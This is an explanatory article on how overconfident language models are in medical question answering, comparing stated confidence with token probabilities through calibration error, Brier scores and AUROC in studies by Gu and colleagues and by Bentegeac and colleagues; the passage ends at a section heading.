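# Overconfident probabilities from language models in medical and general question answering

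## How a language model's probability is read and scored

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can get two kinds of probability for its answers. They can ask the model to write down how likely its answer is to be right, and on many systems they can also read the probability that the model assigned to the answer while producing it. Both are often close to 100%, especially for medical questions. They are overconfident if the answers are right less often than the probabilities indicate.

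*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates overconfidence with an invented consultation. A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98. When the patient then mentions watery diarrhoea about five times a day, the model switches to a urinary tract infection with a confidence of 95, which is also wrong. In a companion version, the model asks more questions first and diagnoses gastroenteritis.

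*Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance* lists the answers that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave on a Polish specialist examination in vascular surgery, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Four of the first ten answers are wrong, and all four are rated 5. The only lower rating among the ten is a 4, for a correct answer. Newer models have the same problem. In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reported that several top commercial models still gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence on a 200-case radiology benchmark.

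For a stated probability of 95% to be useful to a patient or doctor, about 95 in every 100 answers given that probability need to be right, so that the reader can weigh a 5% risk of error against the consequences of acting. Wrong answers also need to tend to get lower probabilities than right ones, so that the reader can tell which answers to check. A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

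### From scores to probabilities

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. If token $k$ has score $z_k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each one by their sum makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the letters A to D have scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. The exponentials are roughly 148.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of A is 148.4 / 159.5, or 93%.

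The probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' scores. With two options, if one scores $d$ higher than the other, its probability is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is 73% for a difference of 1, 95% for 3 and 99.3% for 5. A moderate difference is therefore enough to bring a probability close to certainty.

The program then picks a token. Before the softmax, it divides all the scores by a setting called temperature. Lower values make the highest-scoring token more likely to be picked, and at zero the program always picks it.

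### Three ways to get a confidence

The token probability is the most direct reading. Researchers put a multiple-choice question to the model, find the step at which it produces the letter, and record the softmax value for that letter. They differ in the details. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, took the value as the interface returned it. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, applied the softmax to the answer letters alone, so that the letters share the whole 100% between them. If the raw values are 0.60 for A and 0.30 for the other letters together, with the rest on tokens that aren't letters at all, rescaling lifts A to 0.67. For yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical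 Vision-Language Models* (2026) first adds up the upper- and lower-case variants of each word and then uses

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{P_{\text{Yes}}}{P_{\text{Yes}} + P_{\text{No}}}$$

A score for an open answer has to combine the probabilities of several tokens. Ren and colleagues give an example in which the model answers "appendicitis" in three tokens, "append", "icit" and "is", with probabilities of 0.3204, 0.9722 and 0.9999. Their average is 0.76, which is high largely because the last two tokens are easy to predict once the model has produced "append". The probability of producing the whole word is the product of the three, about 0.31.

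A model writes a stated probability, such as "95", as it writes any other text, and nothing in the softmax ties that number to the probability of the answer letter before it. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a letter and a rating from 0 to 100 in a single prompt, with a fixed template for the reply. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tried percentages and also seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers. They also used P(True), a hybrid method that asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct and reads the token probability of "true".

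A stated probability depends on both the model and how it is asked. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, had models give every option a percentage, with a total of 100. In that format, GPT-4o was underconfident: its confidence averaged 63%, but it answered 74% of the questions correctly.

The remaining method needs neither number. Researchers put the same question to the model $K$ times and take the share of replies that match the commonest one:

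$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i = y^{*}\,]$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th reply, $y^{*}$ is the most common reply, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. In the appendicitis case, Ren and colleagues drew fifteen replies at a temperature of 0.5. Ten were appendicitis, three acute gastroenteritis and two viral gastroenteritis, so the agreement was 67%. A lower temperature would probably have raised the agreement, because it favours outputs that are already the most likely.

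Replies barely vary at temperature zero, so Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, changed the patient's age by up to ten days between fifteen runs, which had no medical significance in their cases. Agreement between runs measures repeatability, so a model that makes the same mistake fifteen times scores 100%.

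For the word "appendicitis", the average token probability is 76%, the agreement is 67%, and the stated probability, which the model gave after a short explanation, is 60%. These readings can differ much more. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option in 500 medical questions with "insufficient information". Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probability for the chosen letter averaged 28%, close to the 25% that an even split over four letters would give.

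### When token probabilities are out of reach

Anyone can ask a model to state a probability or ask it the same question several times. Getting token probabilities requires the model's own files or an interface that returns them, and some companies' interfaces don't. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 for this reason, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues have no token figures for GPT-5. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for token probabilities.

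It can also be hard to get log probabilities from models that write out long reasoning before they answer. According to an error message quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support requests for them. But in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets log probabilities from both models after setting the reasoning effort to none.

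Access wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the number changes its meaning. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for one chain of reasoning and $a$ for the answer. Then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $a$ to question $x$, averaged over all the reasoning the model might have produced. The probability read at the answer letter is only $P(a \mid x, r)$, which is conditional on the one chain of reasoning $r$ that the model did produce. If that chain ends with "so the answer is B", the letter B will get nearly 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound. Estimating $P(a \mid x)$ requires sampling many chains and measuring how often they give the same answer.

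### Calibration, error and ranking

Let $c_i$ be the confidence attached to answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated when, for every value $p$,

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

Of the answers given 80%, in other words, 80% are right. No test set is large enough to check every value separately, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten, and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

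$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's share of right answers and its average confidence. Zero is perfect.

Because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same ECE. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* gives an example from MedGemma, Google's medical model. On X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, its average confidence was 99.2% and its accuracy was 66.3%, and its ECE was 0.329, exactly the difference between them.

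ECE figures from different papers may not be directly comparable because the papers calculate ECE differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score the probabilities of all four options in each question, while Tahermazandarani and colleagues score only that of the chosen option. Bentegeac and colleagues use a variant of ECE whose bins adapt to how the answers are spread across the probability range.

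The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and result:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. At a stated probability of 95%, a right answer scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected score is lowest when the stated probability $c$ equals $q$, so overstating or understating that chance makes the expected score worse.

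Neither measure isolates the second demand, that wrong answers should carry lower numbers. The correctness AUROC does (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them could make calibration much worse without changing the AUROC.

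The outcome AUROC uses the same formula as the correctness AUROC, but applies it to the probability of an event, such as a disease. Each pair consists of one case where the event is true and one where it is false. The two AUROCs can differ sharply. Suppose a model assesses 50 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, and gives a 99% probability of illness to 45 of the ill and 5 of the healthy, and 1% to everybody else. The outcome AUROC is 0.90, so the probabilities are good at separating the ill from the healthy. But if we read each probability as a yes or a no, every answer has 99% confidence, whether right or wrong. The correctness AUROC is therefore 0.5, which means the confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

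### Ten questions, three models

Three hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model 1 gives each answer a 95% probability of being correct. Model 2 gives 90% to seven answers, six of which are right, and 40% to the other three, one of which is right. Model 3 gives 70% to every answer.

| | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Correctness AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | always 95% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
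| Model 2 | 90% or 40% | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.76 |
| Model 3 | always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

Model 2's upper group has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 6/7, or 0.857, and its lower group has a confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.333. Weighting the gap in each group by its share of the answers, 0.7 and 0.3, gives 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. For the AUROC, there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 8 and the lower confidence in 1. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 4) / 21, or about 0.76.

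Model 3 is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify which three answers are wrong. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) notes that a model that gives every case the population average is calibrated by definition. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both calibration and how well the probabilities separate better answers from worse, and it can be split to show the effect of each. With seven in ten answers right, any constant probability scores at least 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model 1's miscalibration adds another 0.0625. Model 2's miscalibration adds less than 0.003, and its separation of better answers from worse subtracts about 0.058.

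*Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports a result close to Model 3. It describes a method for training medical image models to state better confidences. On a hard set of questions, where Qwen2-VL got only about a fifth right, the method cut the ECE from 0.790 to 0.314. The correctness AUROC was 0.501 before and 0.487 after. The stated confidences moved closer to the model's accuracy on average, but they still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

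A high probability is overconfident only if the model's accuracy is lower. If Model 1 had answered ten easier questions and got all ten right, its 95% would have been slightly too low. The same applies to polarised probabilities, which lie mostly near 0 or 1. A model that gives every answer a probability of 99% is overconfident if 66% of the answers are right, but well calibrated if 99% are. A study therefore has to report accuracy alongside a histogram of the probabilities.

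### Base models and what later training adds

The same network can give very different probabilities at different stages of its training, and the studies compare those stages.

A base model is trained only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. At each step the training penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word in some context is "benign" 70% of the time and "malignant" 30%, the average penalty is lowest when the model assigns exactly 0.7 and 0.3, so training pushes the model towards calibration. However, it pushes the model to match how often words appear in the text, and those frequencies match the facts only as far as the text is accurate. Base models are also awkward to use as assistants because they may continue a question with more questions.

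Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of requests and good replies, until it follows requests and can hold a conversation. The examples usually follow a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. "Instruction-tuned" is a loose label. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues find that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than their base models, but the models they call instruction-tuned have typically been through preference training as well.

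In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the model is then trained to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The comparisons reflect calibration only if the people judging consider it when they choose.

Having people judge every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgments. It gives each answer to a request a score $r$, usually fitted so that $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$ matches the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from its original probabilities. In theory, the optimal model multiplies the original odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$.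 If that exponent is 2, odds of 60 to 40 become about 92 to 8, even though the evidence for either answer has not changed.

### Not knowing, and outcomes that nobody could know

Exam questions have an answer key, so if a model gives 60% to the right option, the missing 40% reflects a gap in what it has learned, and a better model could justifiably move towards 100%. Cruz and colleagues instead used prompts that describe a respondent to a US census survey by features such as age and sex, then ask, for instance, whether the person's income was above $50,000. People with identical descriptions fall on both sides of that threshold, so some uncertainty remains however much a model has learned. This is called outcome uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty in statistics, and only more facts about the person can reduce it. Much of clinical prediction involves this kind of uncertainty, such as predicting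 whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month.

A perfect exam candidate could reach a Brier score of 0, but the best achievable score is higher when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients with the same record will develop a disease. The best possible prediction is 30% for each of them, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. A model that gives each patient 1% has the same accuracy, because both predictions amount to answering "no" for everyone, which is right 70 times. However, its Brier score is worse, at 0.29, and its ECE is also 0.29. A probability near 0% or 100% may reflect knowledge on an exam question, but it is an error for these patients.

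## Two-option medical questions put to six open models

Gu, Desai and colleagues asked twelve open models medical questions and compared the models' stated probabilities with the token probabilities of their answers (*Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, *npj Digital Medicine*, December 2024). Token probabilities were better at separating right options from wrong ones. For most models, both kinds of probability were polarised, even on questions the models got wrong. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones have superseded them.

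### The questions and the models

The study used five sets of questions. Two sets, with 299 questions on clinical knowledge and 200 on college medicine, come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice tests. Two more are random samples of 1,000 questions each, one from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and one from its counterpart in mainland China (MCMLE). The fifth set, which is private, pairs progress notes on 200 patients of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, with multiple-choice questions about nine facts about each patient, such as marital status, employment and tobacco use. This set mostly tests whether a model can read a note correctly.

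Gu and colleagues cut every question to two options, the right one and a randomly chosen wrong one, so that they could use the outcome AUROC, which needs an outcome with only two values. They put the right option at A in half the questions and at B in the rest. Having only two options also makes the questions easier, because a guess is right half the time and a randomly chosen wrong option may be one that no doctor would consider. Later studies keep all the options.

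The six large models were Mistral-Large, Qwen2-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Yi-1.5-34B, Gemma-2-27B and Phi-3-medium. They have 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Gu and colleagues also ran a smaller model from each family, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on the USMLE questions and the hospital notes. All twelve models are instruction-tuned.

The prompt asked the model to answer as an experienced doctor, giving a letter, a probability from 0% to 100% that the letter was right, and an explanation, in that order. Because the letter came first, no written reasoning could push its token probability towards 100%. Each model answered the questions once at each of three temperatures (0, 0.3 and 0.7), and the main results are averages over those runs. Gu and colleagues discarded replies that broke the format. These were rare or absent for most models, but made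 up 21.3% of Qwen2-7B's USMLE replies.

### Extracting the two probabilities

A pattern-matching script extracted the letter and the stated probability from each reply. Gu and colleagues used the value their software recorded for that letter as the token probability.

The outcome AUROC is calculated from the probability that A is right, whichever letter the model chose. The paper treats A as the positive outcome but doesn't write out the conversion. The natural one is to keep the model's probability when it answers A and subtract it from 100% when it answers B, so an answer of B at 90% gives A a probability of 10%.

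The software may have changed some of the token probabilities. Gu and colleagues requested them through `output_scores`, a setting in a widely used Hugging Face library. According to the library's documentation, *Utilities for Generation*, this setting returns "processed" scores, while a separate setting returns the unprocessed ones. According to a reply in the forum thread *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied*, the processing can include dividing the scores by the temperature and applying two filters, top-k and top-p, that remove unlikely tokens.

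If the study's code followed that description, the runs at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7 made the token probabilities more extreme than the model's own. If A scores 1 higher than B, for example, the model's own probability for A is 73%. Dividing the scores by 0.7 first raises it to 81%, and dividing by 0.3 raises it to 97%. The run at temperature zero would normally be unaffected, since the program just takes the top token.

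Dividing all the scores by the same number keeps the questions in almost the same order, so it should hardly affect the AUROC, but a top-p filter could. With the filter set at 0.9, any letter with a probability above 90% would be the only one left and would rise to exactly 100%, which would erase the differences between those answers. Gu and colleagues don't mention such a filter, but it would help to explain why the token AUROC on the USMLE questions had a standard deviation across the three runs of 3.2 points for Qwen2-72B and 2.0 for Llama-3.1-70B, but no more than 0.8 for the other four large models.

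### Token probabilities rank the options better

The large models' average accuracy over the five sets ranged from 83.8% for Phi-3-medium to 91.7% for Llama-3.1-70B. The lowest accuracy on any one set was Phi-3-medium's 69.8% on the Chinese examination, and the highest was Qwen2-72B's 96.7% on the same questions. On the hospital notes, every large model scored between 93% and 96%.

The token probability had a higher outcome AUROC than the stated probability in 29 of 30 comparisons (six models on five question sets). The largest difference was 8.1 points, for Phi-3-medium on college medicine. The exception was Qwen2-72B on the USMLE questions, with 90.5% for the stated probability and 89.5% for the token probability. (Gu and colleagues name Llama-3.1-70B as the exception in their text, but their table has its token probability 3.1 points ahead on these questions.) The Qwen2-72B reversal is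 not robust, since a supplementary table, which gives no standard deviations, has the token probability ahead on the same questions, at 93.2% to 90.6%.

Gu and colleagues mark 18 of the 30 differences as statistically significant. Their test compares three runs over the same questions at different temperatures, so a difference that holds up across temperatures might still not hold up with new questions. For example, Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of 85.5% on college medicine with a standard deviation of 0.0, because the three runs agreed. But with 200 questions, the uncertainty from the choice of questions is about 2.5 percentage points.

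Gu and colleagues tried two other prompts on the USMLE questions, and token probability still had a higher AUROC than stated probability for all six models under all three prompts. One new prompt was worded much like the original, while the other showed the model a single answer proposed by a student and asked whether it was correct. The student-answer prompt lowered the AUROC for both kinds of probability. For Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 92.6% to 83.6% for stated probability and from 98.3% to 91.5% for token probability.

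Part of the difference comes from rounding. The models usually stated probabilities in multiples of 10%, so many questions got the same probability, and a tie counts for only half a point in the AUROC. Token probabilities have many more possible values, so they tie less often.

Some stated probabilities also contradicted the model's answer. Gu and colleagues give one example from each large model in which the stated probability is below 50%, which would favour the option the model rejected. In one, Gemma-2-27B had to choose between deep vein thrombosis and colonic angiodysplasia for a 72-year-old man with a heart murmur. It correctly chose angiodysplasia but stated a probability of 10%. The model's answer is right in four of the six examples, but each of these would count as a strong prediction of the wrong option when converted to a probability for A.

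At temperature zero, token probabilities can't contradict the answer in this way because the chosen token is always the most probable one. Gu and colleagues say this is always the case, but at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7 the program sometimes picks the less likely letter.

### An AUROC of 93% from a model that is always certain

As with the ill and healthy patients in the earlier example, a model can reach an outcome AUROC above 90% just by getting most answers right, even if it is equally confident in all of them.

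Take a model that is always 100% certain and answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly, with errors equally common whether the right option is A or B. The AUROC compares pairs of questions, one where A is right and one where B is right. If the model answers both correctly, which happens with probability $a^2$, it gives A 100% in the first question and 0% in the second, so the order is correct. If it gets both wrong, the order is reversed. If it gets just one right, it has chosen the same letter twice, so the two probabilities tie and the pair counts as half. Therefore

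$$\text{AUROC} = a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2a(1-a) = a$$

The outcome AUROC of an always-certain model equals its accuracy. This also holds when errors are more common for one letter, if each letter is right half the time, as in this study.

Accuracy is therefore the baseline for judging these AUROCs. On the USMLE questions, Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of 92.7% and an outcome AUROC of 93.2% for stated probabilities and 96.3% for token probabilities. Always writing "100%" would have given an AUROC of 92.7%, so its stated probabilities added 0.5 points. Gemma-2-27B had an accuracy of 83.4%. Its AUROC was 85.4% for stated probabilities and 90.2% for token probabilities, gains of 2.0 and 6.8 points. Qwen2-72B had an accuracy of 86.7%, to which stated probabilities added 3.8 points and token probabilities added 2.8.

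Gu and colleagues don't compare AUROC with accuracy, but their published tables allow it for every model and dataset. Across the 30 combinations, AUROC averaged 2.1 points above accuracy for stated probabilities and 5.5 points above it for token probabilities. Yi-1.5-34B's stated probabilities on the hospital notes had an AUROC of 92.8%, below its accuracy of 93.6%.

The size of these gains is hard to judge without knowing how large they could have been. When a model answers one question of a pair correctly and the other wrongly, its probabilities put the pair in the correct order if the right answer has the higher confidence. The chance of that is the correctness AUROC. If we call it $\gamma$ and assume that confidence is never below 50% and behaves alike for both letters, then

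$$\text{AUROC} = a^2 + 2a(1-a)\,\gamma$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.5, the outcome AUROC equals the accuracy. When $\gamma$ is 1, the outcome AUROC is $1-(1-a)^2$, the highest possible at accuracy $a$. For Llama-3.1-70B on the USMLE questions, the possible range is 92.7% to 99.5%. The stated probability's outcome AUROC was about a fourteenth of the way up that range, and the token probability's was about halfway up.

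Solving the equation for $\gamma$ gives a rough estimate of the correctness AUROC. The last two columns below were calculated from the published accuracies and outcome AUROCs, not measured by Gu and colleagues.

| USMLE questions | Accuracy | Outcome AUROC, stated | Outcome AUROC, token | Estimated correctness AUROC, stated | Estimated correctness AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.7% | 93.2% | 96.3% | 0.54 | 0.77 |
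| Mistral-Large | 89.2% | 91.8% | 94.1% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2-72B | 86.7% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Phi-3-medium | 83.6% | 86.1% | 92.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 83.4% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 77.6% | 80.6% | 85.4% | 0.59 | 0.72 |

These estimates suggest that the token probabilities were fairly informative about which answers were wrong, while the stated probabilities were only slightly informative. Llama-3.1-70B made only about 73 mistakes in 1,000 questions, so its figures could easily be off by a few hundredths. Qwen2-72B's token figure is even less certain because of the large variation between runs.

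The contradictory replies may also make the stated probabilities look worse than they are. If a model were otherwise always certain, ten right answers in a thousand with a stated probability near zero would lower its outcome AUROC by one point, twice the amount by which Llama-3.1-70B's outcome AUROC exceeds its accuracy. Gu and colleagues don't count how often models gave such replies.

### Smaller models and unbalanced answers

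Stated probabilities got worse faster than token probabilities as the models got smaller. On the USMLE questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an outcome AUROC of 78.0% for stated probabilities and 90.9% for token probabilities, a difference of 12.9 points, compared with 5.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. On the hospital notes, Qwen2-7B reached 97.6% with token probabilities and 83.9% with stated ones. The difference didn't grow in every family. It was 5.4 points for both Gemma models on the USMLE questions, and on the hospital notes it was smaller for the small Yi model than for the large one.

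Gu and colleagues suggest that small models are less sensitive to the probabilities they write, which restates the result more than it explains it. They report accuracy only for the large models, so there is no baseline for the small models' AUROCs.

Gu and colleagues then tested the models when one answer is rare, as a serious disease is among the patients screened for it. They swapped the options in the USMLE questions until A was right in a chosen share of them, down to 5%, and scored the results with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is how often A is right when the model marks A, and recall is how often the model marks A when A is right. The AUPRC summarises precision over all levels of recall as the threshold for marking a question A changes. Random probabilities score about 0.5 when A is right in half the questions and about 0.05 when it is right in 5% of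 them.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the AUPRC of the stated probabilities fell from 0.933 with balanced answers to 0.605 when option A was right 5% of the time, while that of the token probabilities fell only from 0.983 to 0.906. For Gemma-2-27B, it fell from 0.839 to 0.238 with stated probabilities and from 0.901 to 0.516 with token probabilities. The difference in AUPRC between stated and token probabilities widened for most of the large models, but almost disappeared at 5% for the small Yi and Mistral models.

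Much of the fall would happen even if the model's behaviour didn't change. Suppose it gets 92.7% of questions right whichever letter is correct. With 500 questions for each letter, 92.7% of its A answers are right. With 50 questions where A is right and 950 where B is right, it correctly answers A on about 46 and wrongly answers A on about 69, so precision drops to 40%. Ranking the 46 above the 69 by probability can recover most of the lost precision, but the model's probabilities can't separate them this way if nearly all are 90% or 100%.

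This is a good reason to prefer token probabilities when looking for rare cases, but the experiment only partly resembles screening. Swapping letters doesn't make any disease rarer in the questions. A doctor who knows that a disease is rare would lower its probability before examining the patient, but these prompts gave the models no reason to do so.

### Polarised, but how overconfident?

Gu and colleagues plotted both kinds of probability for every large model on every set. For most models, both were heavily polarised, even when the answer was wrong. Token probabilities rarely fell between 40% and 60%. That range is narrow, because with two options a probability falls in it only if their scores differ by less than about 0.4. In a run at temperature 0.3, if the library divided the scores by the temperature before computing probabilities, the original scores would have to differ by less than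 about 0.12.

Mistral-Large and Phi-3-medium were exceptions on the Chinese examination and the hospital notes. Their token probabilities were widely spread, though their stated probabilities still clustered at the extremes.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident about most of their predictions because the probabilities for wrong answers were polarised. But they report no calibration error, Brier score or average confidence, so the size of the overconfidence is unknown, and it could be small for the most accurate models. If Llama-3.1-70B had given every USMLE answer a probability of 95%, including the wrong ones, its average confidence would have been only 2.3 points above its accuracy. The overconfidence is clearer in Phi-3-medium's stated probabilities on the Chinese examination. These were polarised although 30% of the answers were wrong, and probabilities that are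 mostly near certainty cannot match an accuracy of 70%.

*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) tests models from four of the same families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi) on judging statements of medical knowledge, and plots calibration curves, which show accuracy at each level of confidence. The general-purpose models were far from perfectly calibrated. Of two models trained further on medical text, MEDITRON-7B was overconfident when its confidence was between 0.4 and 0.8, and MELLAMA-13B was close to calibrated.

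Three of the four researchers behind the 2024 study returned to the question in a conference talk in November 2026. In *Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions*, Gu, Wyss and colleagues (2026) used two measures of calibration and found that calibration improves as models evolve. Token probabilities were calibrated at least as well as stated ones. The abstract does not give the size of the improvement.

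Some recent models are still extremely overconfident. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. On closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers, Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 100.0% confidence with 80.3% accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance. InternVL3-38B averaged 87.1% confidence with 82.5% accuracy, and its AUROC was 0.695.

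### Memorised answers and weak arithmetic

Gu and colleagues considered whether the models were confident because they had seen the test questions during training. Public exam questions circulate widely online, and a model that has memorised an answer will give it a probability close to 100%. But most of the distributions were still polarised for the hospital notes, which were private, so the models couldn't have trained on them. They therefore argue that the confidence is "an intrinsic property of the LLMs" rather than a result of leaked test data.

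The first half of that argument is reasonable, because leaked answers can't explain polarised probabilities on notes that never leaked. They are also a poor explanation for high confidence in wrong answers, since a model that had memorised the answer would usually get it right. Leaked answers could still have made the probabilities on the public exams more extreme.

The hospital notes are weaker evidence than they seem because the large models answered 93% to 96% of those questions correctly, which justified most of their high probabilities. A private set of questions that the models often got wrong would have been a harder test.

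"Intrinsic" is a much stronger claim, and the study's results count against it. Mistral-Large and Phi-3-medium had widely spread token probabilities on the same notes that the argument relies on. The contrast between Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B also suggests that the degree of overconfidence varies by model. All twelve models in the study were instruction-tuned, so it can't show whether the polarisation was there before that training. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) attributes inflated confidence to instruction tuning and preference training, but testing that explanation requires comparing models before and after training.

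The other explanation is weak arithmetic. Gu and colleagues point out that language models have trouble reasoning with numbers, which is a reason to doubt any probability they write. This fits the rounding to tens, the right answers with a stated probability of 0%, and the larger deficit in small models. Weak arithmetic may make stated probabilities worse than token probabilities, but it can't explain why both are polarised, because a model doesn't have to write or understand a number to produce token probabilities.

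As a remedy, Gu and colleagues propose training models to state probabilities that match their token probabilities. If this worked, the stated probabilities would probably rank answers better, but they would also keep any overconfidence in the token probabilities unless the developers corrected it first.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to questions with more than two options, to other tasks such as extracting information from text, or to fields outside medicine. They also left out closed models and prompts that ask for reasoning before the answer, because token probabilities are difficult to get in those cases.

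## Medical licensing questions: stated confidence against token probability

Licensing exams usually offer four or five options, so a model can spread its probability over several plausible answers. Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability in nine models on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams, keeping all the answer options. The models stated high confidence whether their answers were right or wrong. Token probabilities were usually high too, but they separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

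Three of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), and two each came from Meta, Microsoft and Google. All nine date from 2024 or earlier. In each reply, the model gave its answer letter and then a confidence rating from 0 to 100, without writing any reasoning. The main runs used a temperature of zero.

Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o. Median stated confidence ranged only from 90 for Llama-3.1-70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and the ratings came in multiples of five. Median token probabilities were similar, from 93% for Phi-3-Medium to 100% for GPT-4. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 71 to 99 for Phi-3-Medium's median. That interval is far too wide for a median of about 2,500 answers, so it probably shows how much the individual probabilities varied.

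The model often put nearly all the token probability on one letter when its answer was right, but frequently divided it among several letters when its answer was wrong.

The table below shows the correctness AUROC of both measures. It also shows the shares of right and wrong answers that pass each model's best threshold, the cut-off with the largest difference between those two shares.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Right / wrong answers passing, stated | Right / wrong answers passing, token |
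|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 95% / 91% | 66% / 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 70% / 51% | 71% / 17% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 66% / 26% | 79% / 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 76% / 63% | 64% / 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 90% / 72% | 66% / 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 55% / 52% | 44% / 12% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 80% / 68% | 67% / 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 40% / 24% | 62% / 26% |
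| Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 17% / 10% | 60% / 19% |

Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in every model. The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges, such as 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The results also support the rough estimates made earlier from Gu and colleagues' two-option questions, which for Gemma-2-27B were 0.57 for stated confidence and 0.75 for token probability.

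### How many errors a threshold catches

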